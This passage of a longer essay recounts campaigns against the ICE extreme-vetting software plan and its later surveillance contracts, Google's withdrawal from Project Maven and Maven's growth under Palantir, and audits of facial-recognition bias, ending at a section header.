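The signers first objected that nobody had defined what ICE wanted to predict. A bank can train a program on old loans because it knows which borrowers repaid. But no law defined a positively contributing member of society, so nobody could determine which past immigrants had become one or check the program's predictions later. The signers concluded that "no computational methods can provide reliable or objective assessments" of such traits.

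Developers would therefore have to use proxies, or measurable substitutes for what they could not measure directly. The signers gave two examples in passages reprinted in The Intercept's *Trump’s “Extreme-Vetting” Software Will Discriminate Against Immigrants*. A contractor might use income as a proxy for a person's contribution to society, though it is a poor measure of what people do for their communities. A contractor might also treat a Facebook post criticising American foreign policy as a sign of a threat to the national interest. David Robinson, one of the signers, said a contractor could keep adjusting the formula until it liked the answers and then call the result objective.

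Terrorism is easier to define, but it offers very few cases to learn from. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist who signed the letter, spoke of "a couple cases a year" in The Indiana Lawyer's *Federal ‘extreme vetting’ plan castigated by tech experts*. With so few cases, if four out of five known attackers happened to use the same messaging app, a program might treat the app as a warning sign. To show how rare attacks were, the signers cited an estimate that between 1975 and 2015, an American's yearly chance of dying in one on American soil was 1 in 3.6 million. That estimate is based on the number of victims, though, and a program would need data on perpetrators.

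The signers also warned of a very large number of false positives, for the same reason the computer scientists had given about Total Information Awareness. Robinson pointed out that proxies such as income, native language or family size could work against people from particular cultures, while the decisions would appear to come from a neutral calculation.

The argument was strongest against the test of social contribution and weaker against predicting ordinary crime, which ICE also wanted to do. Kroll himself said that the criminal justice system has plenty of cases for algorithms to learn from, so the main technical problems in that part of the plan would have been error and bias.

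Two people from contracting firms thought the critics had gone too far. Bill Carney, who had attended an ICE meeting, said the system would only expand data work that companies already did for the government, and would give contractors no authority to grant or refuse anything. Jacob Shapiro, a Princeton politics professor who had attended as president of the analytics firm Giant Oak, said some ways of meeting ICE's objectives could make vetting fairer and faster, although others could be biased. Both had a commercial interest in the field. Shapiro's point is still reasonable for tasks such as matching records, but it does not help with a test that nobody has defined. Carney's point about authority depends on how closely officials would have examined the thousands of names the software sent them.

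### The second letter and the petition to IBM

The legal scholars Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University and Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, organised the campaign. They arranged for 56 civil rights, immigration and privacy groups, including the ACLU and Amnesty International, to send a separate letter on the same day. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Coalition Letter to DHS Opposing Extreme Vetting Initiative* (2017) gives the full text.

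The groups quoted the technical experts and added legal and political objections. They called the plan "tailor-made for discrimination" because its criteria came from a travel ban that courts had blocked as discriminatory. They argued that visitors and their American relatives would censor themselves online. They also objected to the minimum of 10,000 leads because ICE had not specified how many had to be sound. They noted that even people misread social media, and that officials had reportedly barred British tourists over a Twitter joke about "destroying" America. The groups asked DHS to publicly and immediately halt all work on the program.

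The Brennan Center's *Tech Experts & Civil Rights Groups to DHS* (2017) describes a petition started by the Center for Media Justice and other grassroots groups, which asked IBM to explain its interest in the contract. IBM was a promising target because it had recently spoken up for immigrants. The organisers also lobbied potential contractors privately. Open MIC (2017), a group that works with shareholders in technology companies, warned that any company taking part would face "significant business and reputational risks". Bedoya said the organisers' "real hope" was that contractors would refuse the work.

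Unlike the physicists in 1985, the signers did not pledge to withhold their own labour. A contractor could still read the letter as a warning that it might win the contract and then fail to deliver. IBM replied that its attendance at the July meeting was routine and that, with no active project, it was too early to say whether it would bid. It later said it would not work on projects that went against its values, including its opposition to discrimination.

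### From November 2017 to May 2018

ICE kept to its plan at first. At an industry conference, apparently on the same day as the letters, its officials said they still wanted algorithms to assess the danger posed by visa holders. They had already given the program a milder name, "Visa Lifecycle Vetting". Louis Rodi, a senior ICE official, told the companies there that he was sure suitable tools existed, ProPublica reported. He also acknowledged that social media alone had not yet given ICE a reason to refuse anyone a visa.

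In early March 2018, ICE published a forecast that it would spend $100 million on the project, according to Just Security's *DHS’ Constant Vetting Initiative*. The Congressional Black Caucus wrote to DHS to oppose it. On 8 March, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) asked members of the House Committee on Homeland Security to intervene. CDT's letter, *DHS Visa Lifecycle Vetting Initiative* (2018), describes DHS as still looking for a company to do machine-learning analysis. On 6 April, three senior Democrats on the committee urged DHS to stop. Their announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson, Vela, Rice* (2018), cited the opposition of more than 50 technology experts.

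On 17 May the *Washington Post* reported that ICE had dropped the machine-learning requirement. Techdirt's *ICE Drops Extreme Vetting Software Plan* (2018) quotes the newspaper's account, in which an official said the agency had found no "out-of-the-box" software that could monitor people as well as it wanted. Carissa Cutrell, an ICE spokeswoman, said ICE had moved from a technology contract to a labour contract after consulting industry and other agencies about current technology. Another official called a labour contract "just the best fit", according to *US visa enforcement scraps extreme automated vetting plan* (2018).

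### The contract for human analysts

ICE asked for bids for the new work on 4 June 2018, and eight companies responded. It chose SRA International, a General Dynamics company, which had quoted $113,051,362. ManTech, which had quoted about $1.2 million less, protested. GAO partly upheld the protest in *ManTech Advanced Systems International, Inc* (2018) because ICE had marked ManTech down for a weakness that both bids shared. GAO recommended a new evaluation, but General Dynamics kept the work. According to records later released to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, the award was worth about $101.2 million.

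| | Plan in 2017 | Replacement in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the first judgement | Machine-learning software | About 180 contracted analysts |
| Who comes under scrutiny | All visa applicants and holders | About 10,000 visitors whom ICE had marked as high-risk |
| How long monitoring lasts | A visitor's whole stay | Until the visitor gains legal residency |
| Numerical target | At least 10,000 leads a year | No quota for the analysts, according to ICE |
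| Expected price | About $100 million | More than $100 million |

ICE dropped the part of the program that the experts had criticised most, but continued to monitor what foreign visitors wrote online. *ICE Backs Down on “Extreme Vetting” Automated Social Media Scanning*, from the government watchdog group POGO, welcomed the change but argued that the figure of 10,000 people was still effectively a quota, because ICE had chosen the number first. Human Rights Watch's *US Immigration Officials Pull Plug on High-Tech ‘Extreme Vetting’* reported that analysts would still apply the criteria from the travel ban, while POGO wrote that ICE had not said whether they would. If analysts did apply those criteria, the experts' first objection applied to them too, because people can't measure an undefined quality any better than a program can.

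EFF went further and concluded that the only real change seemed to be the new name. But the cost of labour suggests that dropping the software also limited how many people ICE could watch. With 180 analysts for the five and a half years the contract could last, the original quote comes to about $114,000 per analyst per year, and each analyst would follow about 56 people. To watch a million people this way, ICE would need some 18,000 analysts and about $2 billion a year. Software could have covered them for much less. This was only a practical limit, however, and would last until ICE found software it liked. The program continued under President Joe Biden, and ICE still requested "derogatory information" about visitors in the contract documents.

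### Why ICE dropped the software

ICE never publicly credited its critics. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the agency had "agreed with us", but ICE's stated reason was that suitable software did not exist. Washington Technology's *ManTech protests General Dynamics win of controversial DHS-ICE contract* (2018) made the similar point that a company would have had to build the system from scratch, which would have taken years and could easily have run over budget.

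The timing casts doubt on that explanation. Companies were supposed to tell ICE by early August 2017 what they could supply, but in November Rodi still expected to find suitable tools, and the following March ICE still planned to spend $100 million. The companies' first answers evidently did not persuade ICE to give up. Later discussions may have, but ICE has published no record showing that they did.

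Criticism had grown in the meantime, and an internal email suggests that it mattered. EFF obtained the email after suing for records in 2022. In it, an ICE official recalled "significant pushback" from several directions, including Congress, and wrote that "as a result" ICE had modified its strategy and renamed the program around May 2018. The email is better evidence than a press statement because the official had no obvious reason to flatter campaigners. But the official was recalling events during a discussion of a different lawsuit and got at least one date wrong, since ICE was using the new name by November 2017. The official also did not mention the technical experts.

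The experts had helped create the congressional pressure, so it is only partly a rival explanation. The three House Democrats cited them, and the claim that the system would be "ineffective and inaccurate" gave members of Congress an argument beyond their opposition to Trump's immigration policy. Those Democrats were in the minority and could not cut off the funding themselves. POGO also mentions opposition from senators.

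Saving money is a poor explanation for ICE's switch to human analysts, since they cost as much as ICE had expected to spend on the automated project. Fear of an expensive failure is more plausible, and the experts had given ICE and its contractors good reason to fear one. It is harder to tell whether the campaign scared companies away. IBM distanced itself from the project, but Microsoft, Accenture and Deloitte all attended the November conference, and nobody has published a list of companies that declined to bid on the software.

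The letter probably contributed to the decision, mostly by giving Congress and the press a technical argument they could repeat. ICE might well have made the same decision without it once companies had to promise a working product. According to Sharma, Richmond, California, responded directly to the machine-learning proposal by barring city departments from dealing with companies that supported extreme vetting, a consequence that is easier to trace than the letter's effect on ICE. Sharma warned in January 2019 that the industry had learned from ICE's request that there was demand for such software.

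### AI monitoring since 2025

After Trump returned to office in 2025, ICE began buying automated tools again. In October, Schwenk (2025) reported in *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* that the agency had bought surveillance software from Zignal Labs, which also supplies the Pentagon and the Israeli military. ICE also drafted a contract for outside analysts to search social media and other open sources for people it wanted to deport. The draft, *Performance Work Statement* (2025), describes the task as identifying and locating people who threaten public safety or national security. The analysts' work would run around the clock, according to Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025).

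The monitoring now extends to Americans who criticise ICE. In December 2026 the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published documents on a plan to watch "all social media activities" in real time. Wilkins's *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (2026) reports that ICE had asked contractors for daily summaries of "negative references to ICE" and said the purpose was to identify threats to its lawful work. ICE then hired Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). Focal News' *ICE Contractors Authorized to Track Social Media in Real Time* (2026) reports that contractors are allowed to locate users and build psychological profiles of them. According to Krištopaitytė's *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*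 (2026), one document suggested that people could opt out by not posting.

Levinson-Waldman warned in 2017 that a surveillance tool adopted for one purpose tends to spread to others. Her warning looks sound, though there is no evidence that the new contracts grew out of the old vetting program. ICE's return to automated tools also gives some support to its 2018 explanation, because an agency that gave up software only for lack of a good product would probably buy one later. But a new administration with stricter immigration goals might have bought one anyway.

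In 2017 the civil rights groups pointed out that software struggled to tell whether a post was positive or negative, and that most tools failed in languages other than English. Those arguments are weaker now, because current language models do far better at both. There is still no definition of what the software should predict, and there are still too few real terrorists for it to learn from. But these objections apply only to prediction. They don't apply to a system that collects criticism of ICE and summarises it every day, which can deter people from speaking even if it is accurate.

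That is a question more for constitutional lawyers than for computer scientists, and the most prominent challenge since 2025 has come through the courts. In October 2025, three labour unions represented by EFF sued the State Department and DHS over a program that uses AI and other automated tools to monitor the speech of non-citizens living lawfully in the United States. EFF (2025) said that the surveillance had frightened both citizens and non-citizens into silence and made it harder for the unions to reach their members. EFF (2026) announced that Judge Alvin Hellerstein had refused the government's request to dismiss the case on 1 October 2026. The unions can now pursue their claim, but the court has not yet decided whether the program is lawful.

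## Google and Project Maven, 2018 to the present

The organisers of the letters against extreme vetting had hoped that contractors would refuse the work. In spring 2018, Google employees pushed their company into giving up a military contract for Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started in April 2017 to apply AI to drone video.

### What Maven did and what Google supplied

American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unwatched, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington research institute CSIS. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, wanted software to do the first viewing. The journalist Katrina Manson tells his story in her book *Project Maven*, which Kraus (2026) reviewed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Before the project had formal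 approval, a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration. The start-up's program put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared in the video, and this helped win over Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence.

Engineers build such a program by showing a model many labelled pictures until it can recognise the same kinds of object in new ones. Maven's models marked vehicles, buildings and people. They checked each video frame separately, so an object's label vanished in any frame where the model missed it. Manson said in Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that this flicker distracted the people watching. A solid label over a person could also hide a weapon that an outline would leave visible. Special forces in Somalia, where Maven first tried its software in the field, found it useless and disconnected it. They later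 started using it again with a Maven contractor's help. Although an algorithm spotted somebody hiding in the bushes during one raid whom the human screeners had missed, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

Cukor had wanted to work with DeepMind or Google Brain, Google's two leading AI laboratories, but neither answered him. He turned to Google Cloud, which rents out computing and was looking for customers. He hoped it would supply object-recognition models and a digital map, similar to Google Earth, on which commanders could see the detections next to other intelligence. In October 2017 General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, visited 50 members of Google's team. The following week Google staff travelled to Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would test their work.

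Google signed the contract in September 2017 as a partner of ECS Federal, a Virginia staffing company, an arrangement that kept Google's name out of public view. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, later told employees that it was worth "only" $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales at Google, said that spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the program grew. The Intercept took this to mean Google's expected revenue, though it could also mean the Pentagon's spending on all of Maven's suppliers.

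Google's executives also saw Maven as a way to win bigger contracts. Black called the project "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently meaning the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up security certification of Google's cloud, which Black considered "priceless". The executives worried more about publicity than about the work itself. Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief AI scientist, advised colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI", according to emails quoted by SiliconANGLE.

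### March to June 2018

Employees learned of the project in late February, when someone described it on an internal mailing list. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) made it public on the technology site Gizmodo on 6 March. The same day, The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting* (2018) revealed the arrangement with ECS and reported that the software would help analysts interpret images from 1,100 drones. Google replied that its part was "nonoffensive", since its software would not fly drones or launch weapons, and that it was mostly providing open-source code the Pentagon could have used anyway.

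In April, employees sent an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. About 3,000 people had signed it when it became public, and the total soon passed 4,000. The letter declared that "Google should not be in the business of war" and demanded that the company cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. This broad wording suited both groups of employees that Kate Conger, one of the two Gizmodo reporters, described to PBS News Hour: some rejected any work for the military, while others feared that a computer would eventually decide whether to carry out a drone strike.

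Academics outside Google also wrote a letter, asking the company to end the contract, develop no military technology, keep personal data out of military use and support a treaty against autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who had testified about autonomous weapons at the United Nations, wrote it with others including Lilly Irani, a former Google employee. The letter had just over 90 signatures at its release, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and more than 700 by 1 June. About a dozen Google employees resigned in protest.

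On 1 June, Greene told the cloud division that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", as Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. Google would work on the project until March 2019 and then let the contract lapse. On 7 June, Pichai published Google's AI Principles. In them, Google ruled out AI for weapons, technology meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that broke international norms. It also said it would keep working with governments and militaries in other ways.

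The employees got less than they had asked for. Google finished the work under the Maven contract and declined to renew it, when they had wanted it cancelled. They had also asked the company to renounce warfare technology, but it renounced weapons and kept the right to sell the armed forces other things. Its break with Maven was also incomplete. In early 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice-president, told staff by email that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, though not on its AI services. The Intercept, which obtained the email, could not find out who the new company was or what it would run there.

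### Why Google gave way

The letter is easier to credit here than in the earlier cases because the usual alternative explanations are missing. Maven was not short of money, since a month after the news broke the Pentagon gave it another $100 million. No court or legislature told Google to stop. Less than three months after the disclosure and about two months after the letter, the company gave up a contract that its sales team expected to grow.

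Bad publicity is the best remaining alternative explanation. Before the contract became public, Li had warned that it would be "red meat to the media". But employees caused much of the coverage. They talked to reporters without permission and leaked emails. The letter and the resignations each gave newspapers another story. The publicity would have been much milder without the revolt.

Google could also give up the contract without losing much money. Conger pointed out that $15 million was very little for a company of its size, and Google did not yet have the larger sums it expected. A supplier already earning $250 million a year from Maven might have resisted longer. In her leaked remarks, Greene gave staff no reason for the decision and stressed that the contract had always been for 18 months.

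The academics probably mattered less than the employees. They had expert standing, but they could not stop work on the project, and thousands of employees had already signed their own letter when the academics' letter came out. Google did little of what only the academics had asked for. According to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), Google made no promise about personal data at the time of its June announcement, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was still pressing it to support a treaty that summer.

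### Maven without Google

The Pentagon kept Maven going. Google's algorithms remained in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them, and stopped only because Apple bought it in early 2020. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* reported that Microsoft and Amazon also took on work that Google had given up. Microsoft had helped Maven in its early days, and Amazon's cloud already handled some of its computing in 2017.

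Palantir gained the most. After Google's decision, Cukor flew to see the company and asked it to build the map display he had wanted from Google. Palantir hesitated because it wanted to analyse the data, not just display it. It then spent six months building a pilot in competition with other firms, some of which dropped out. The pilot became the Maven Smart System. Critics accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, which he denied, and Manson knows of no finding against him. In December 2019, The Next Web (2019) repeated a report that Palantir was also building AI to analyse drone video for Maven, under the internal name "Tron".

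The original Maven models only detected objects, but the system Palantir built covers most of the steps between seeing a target and striking it. A model draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video, and a person checks it. The software then suggests aircraft or other weapons and compares their distance, time to strike and fuel needs. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an Army corps using the system matched the performance of the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war, which had needed more than 2,000.

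Many officers came to see the system as useful because of the war in Ukraine. From 2022 the same corps used it to find Russian targets and pass their locations to Ukrainian forces, as many as 267 in a day. The contracts and the number of users then grew quickly. The table draws on the leaked emails, CSIS, Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024), DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) and Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

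| Date | Contract | Users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2017 | $25–30 million in all, with $15 million for Google over 18 months | None yet |
| May 2024 | $480 million over five years for Palantir | Thousands planned, at five military commands |
| May 2025 | Ceiling raised to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 | More than 20,000 |
| January 2026 | Unchanged | About 50,000 |
| September 2026 | Unchanged | More than 100,000 |

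Spread over the five years or so from May 2024, the higher ceiling comes to roughly $250 million a year, about the sum in Black's 2017 email. A ceiling is only the most the Pentagon may spend, and Google might never have won so much of the work. Still, the forecast that so alarmed employees was about right, and the money went to another company.

In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group POGO, said that this put Maven "in as permanent a position as a program can get". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every regional command was already using the system. The Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion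 for Maven and a related system in the 2027 budget.

The United States has also used Maven heavily in its war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. He said it had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. On 1 October 2026 the Marine Corps extended access to authorised staff at every level, according to Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. NATO bought a version in 2025, and Poland has now signed a contract for its own, according to Adamowski (2026) in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

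The protest may have delayed Maven. Kraus calls Google's departure a major setback, but nobody has measured how long the delay was. Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest, and Palantir had a pilot of the display after six months of work. But Manson found that the software stayed poor for years, and Google's engineers might have improved it sooner. A delay of some months seems likely, and a longer one is possible.

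The program also became more secretive. Soon after the Google controversy, the Pentagon exempted Maven from journalists' freedom-of-information requests, and its budget is classified. Officials may have had reasons unrelated to the controversy, but the result resembles what happened to Total Information Awareness, parts of which survived in an agency that published much less. Google employees had been able to object to Maven because colleagues told them about it, but people outside the Pentagon now find it harder to learn what the system does.

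The signers' fears about where the technology would lead were largely correct. Manson found that Maven's staff had been working from the start on putting AI aboard drones, and perhaps missiles, which campaigners had suspected but could not prove. Humans still approve the targets, but one officer described accepting the algorithm's results in quick succession, "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who oversaw the system's early use for Ukraine, agreed that it was a weapons system and expected the whole process to become automatic. Google's description of its work as nonoffensive was accurate about what its software did in 2018 but gave little idea of Maven's purpose.

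### Did the withdrawal do harm?

Supporters of military AI object that when a company like Google withdraws, it helps America's rivals. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, compared the race to adopt AI with the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. If the comparison holds, and China's government can call on all of its companies, then a refusal by one of the best American laboratories gives China time. The argument depends on how much the refusal slowed the Pentagon. The gain to China was probably small, because Google finished its contract, its algorithms stayed in use, and competitors were eager to replace it. The gain would have been larger if Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had also refused, as many of the protesters would have liked.

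After an American drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul in August 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Maven had no part in the strike. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract was unconvinced by such claims: "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how."

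Kraus answers that the software can save lives by detecting civilians whom tired analysts miss. That is plausible, since an algorithm detected a person in the bushes in Somalia whom people had overlooked. But recognising a car and its passengers does not show whether they are dangerous, which is often harder to determine. The history of the software also weakens the charge. Google's algorithms were used in Afghanistan through 2019, and the firm that took them over left because Apple bought the company, more than a year before the strike. The protest led to the handover, but Apple's decision contributed at least as much to any gap that followed.

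The engineer's doubt is more convincing when applied to the war as a whole. Better detection may make each strike more accurate, but it also makes strikes quicker and cheaper to plan, so commanders may order more of them. CSIS estimates that the Maven Smart System allowed ten times as many strikes on the first day of the Iran war as would have been possible before. If each strike became half as likely to kill a civilian but there were ten times as many, five times as many strikes would kill civilians. Nobody has published figures showing whether the real effect is better or worse than this.

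Another objection is that if the engineers who worry about errors refuse the work, colleagues who worry less will do it. Manson's book has some evidence for this. When an applicant for a job on Maven wrote that he wanted "to reduce the non-American population", the early team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered him the job. An influential team member liked to say that people who could not build AI talked about AI ethics, though he says he only meant that he feared AI that worked badly more than unethical AI.

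Cautious engineers can improve a project from inside only if their managers listen to them. Google's managers had hidden this project from most of the staff, and in the emails that Conger read, they discussed public relations much more than ethics. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, has said that people working on general-purpose technology did not expect to end up working for a defence contractor. Some of these engineers might have made Maven's software safer if they had stayed, but it was the threat to leave that led Google to adopt written limits on weapons and surveillance.

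### What became of Google's pledge

Google withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI contract in October 2018, four months after it published its AI Principles. Belfield lists the withdrawal among the events that followed the employees' protest. The principles may have contributed, but Google also had reason to think it would lose, so it gave up little by withdrawing. The Pentagon intended to choose a single supplier, most observers expected Amazon to win, and SiliconANGLE had judged Google an unlikely winner on the day Google announced the end of its Maven work.

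The limits also covered only what Google itself would design, so the company could get around them by supporting other firms. In July 2019 The Intercept (2019) reported complaints from Google workers that the company was now giving money and technical help to firms that sold AI to the Pentagon and the police.

Castelino had doubted in 2018 that the principles were enough to hold Google to account, and those doubts were justified. Google had written the principles itself, no outsider could enforce them, and in February 2025 the company removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its website after six years and eight months. By then, large language models had given AI companies a new product to sell to the armed forces, rivals were competing for the same contracts, and the war in Ukraine had made military work more respectable in Silicon Valley.

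The protest nevertheless affected Google for several years. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, concludes that it made the company wary of any project for the American defence industry. By the spring of 2026, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and staff who objected had less leverage after years of layoffs and tighter control of internal discussion. Some caution may remain. Google dropped out of a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg and cited in BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Google attributed its withdrawal to a lack of resources.

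### The boycott of KAIST

The boycott of KAIST over its suspected weapons work with Hanwha took place in the same month as the Google letter but ended much sooner, with KAIST giving its assurance within days. The fifty signers were far fewer than the Google employees who signed, but their demand was narrower and their threat was explicit. The threat also covered the whole university, not only the centre they suspected. It would therefore have mostly harmed departments that had nothing to do with Hanwha, which gave the rest of the university a reason to want a quick settlement.

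KAIST's assurance was harder to check than Google's decision, however. Google let a signed contract lapse on a known date, which reporters could verify. They also discovered that the successor would use Google's servers. KAIST could keep its word without ending its partnership with Hanwha, and neither Belfield nor Castelino mentions an inspection or an independent review. Outsiders could read the centre's published papers, but a weapons maker has good reasons to keep joint research confidential.

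The wording of the promise made it even harder to check, because governments have not agreed on what "autonomy" means in a weapon after more than a decade of talks at the United Nations. A laboratory could build software that recognises vehicles in drone video and truthfully say that it was not building an autonomous weapon, as Google could in 2018. A list of the centre's projects with Hanwha would have been easier to check than a promise about its intentions.

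## Letters against police use of facial recognition

In June 2018, the month Google announced it would let its Maven contract lapse, Amazon employees asked their chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to stop selling face-recognition software to the police. Rekognition was less than two years old, and its users included the police in Orlando, Florida, and a sheriff's office in Oregon. Amazon refused for two years, then changed its policy in June 2020, sixteen days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a killing that did not involve face recognition.

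### How a face search produces a false match

A face-matching program converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. Engineers train it so that two photographs of the same person usually produce similar lists. To identify a stranger, the program compares the stranger's list with the list for every photograph in a database, scores how similar they are, and returns the people whose scores are above a threshold. Police can run this search after a crime with a single picture. They can also use live recognition, in which a camera scans everyone who walks past and the program compares their faces with a watchlist.

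The operator chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. Lowering this threshold finds more of the people the police want, but also more strangers who look like them. The score is not the probability that a match is correct, so a score of 80 per cent does not mean that four in five such matches are right.

The number of false matches depends on the size of the database as much as on the threshold. If the chance that two different people score above the threshold is *f*, a search of *N* photographs will return about *fN* wrong people on average. In July 2018 the ACLU used Rekognition, at its default threshold of 80 per cent, to compare photographs of every member of Congress with about 25,000 arrest photographs. The ACLU's *Coalition Letter to Amazon* reports that the software falsely matched 28 members, a disproportionate share of them people of colour. The test involved about 13 million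 comparisons, so about one in 480,000 produced a false match. At that rate, a search of ten million photographs would return about 21 wrong people.

Amazon replied that a confidence threshold of 80 per cent was fine for photographs of "hot dogs, chairs, animals", as Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reported, but that it advised the police to use at least 95 per cent. Matt Wood, a senior manager at Amazon, then recommended 99 per cent and said that Amazon had found no false matches when it repeated the test at that setting on a larger database. But Amazon left the choice to its customers, and the Oregon sheriff's office did not apply the recommended threshold. Gizmodo concluded that Amazon's defence of the software did not match how the police used it.

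### The letters of 2018

Civil liberties groups wrote the first letter, dated 22 May 2018, demanding that Amazon "stop powering a government surveillance infrastructure" (ACLU of Northern California, 2018). Nearly 70 organisations had signed it by 18 June, when the ACLU delivered it to Amazon with more than 150,000 petition signatures. The ACLU also delivered *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (ACLU, 2018), in which investors made the same demand.

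The employees went further in their letter, asking Amazon to end sales to police and to stop providing computing services to Palantir and other companies that helped the immigration agency ICE, according to Computing's *Amazon workers urge Bezos to stop selling facial recognition tech*. They also asked for more openness about the company's work. "We refuse to build the platform that powers ICE," they wrote in the text Gizmodo published, which made the letter partly a non-participation pledge. Amazon would not comment on the letter on the record. The Independent quoted Amazon's earlier argument that life would be much worse "if we outlawed new technology because some people could choose to abuse the technology".

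The employees' threat was weaker than the one Google had faced two months earlier. That October, an anonymous Amazon employee wrote that 450 colleagues had signed, about a ninth of the number at Google. The signers were also asking for more. Rekognition was a standard product that any customer could rent, so Amazon would have had to turn away a whole class of buyers rather than cancel a single contract or let it lapse.

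The coalition wrote again in January 2019, in a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2019), to "reiterate our demand". By then dozens of members of Congress had raised concerns, but Amazon was still selling facial recognition to government agencies. Investors had little influence either. At Amazon's annual meeting that May, only about 2 per cent of votes supported a proposal to stop government sales.

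### The audits

The researchers who later wrote to Amazon relied on audits, which are tests that outsiders run on a company's product. The first, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. Gender classification is easier than identifying someone, and companies sold it bundled with other face-analysis tools.

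Joy Buolamwini, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, suspected that existing test sets hid failures because they contained too few dark-skinned people. In two well-known sets, about 80 and 86 per cent of the subjects had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped as lighter or darker.

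In tests in April and May 2017, the three programs classified between 88 and 94 per cent of the faces correctly, but they misclassified between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the test set but accounted for more than 60 per cent of the errors.

Buolamwini and Gebru found the same gap when they tested only the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and showed people of many skin types. They ran this check because the European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits, which could have explained the gap. They did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, since the programs' training data might also have lacked certain face shapes or styles of appearance.

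The researchers had sent their results to the companies in December 2017, before naming them in public. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test to see whether the companies had improved, and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
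| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon's program made no errors on lighter-skinned men. All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within about seven months, and Microsoft and IBM referred to the audit when they did so. It is hard to rule out that they would have improved anyway, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos performed in 2017. Still, the largest gains came for the group the audit had singled out, so the audit probably affected what the companies worked on.

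The fixes created other problems. IBM assembled a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to their use for face recognition. A more accurate program is also more useful for surveillance, which the civil liberties groups opposed regardless of accuracy.

### Amazon's reply and the researchers' letter

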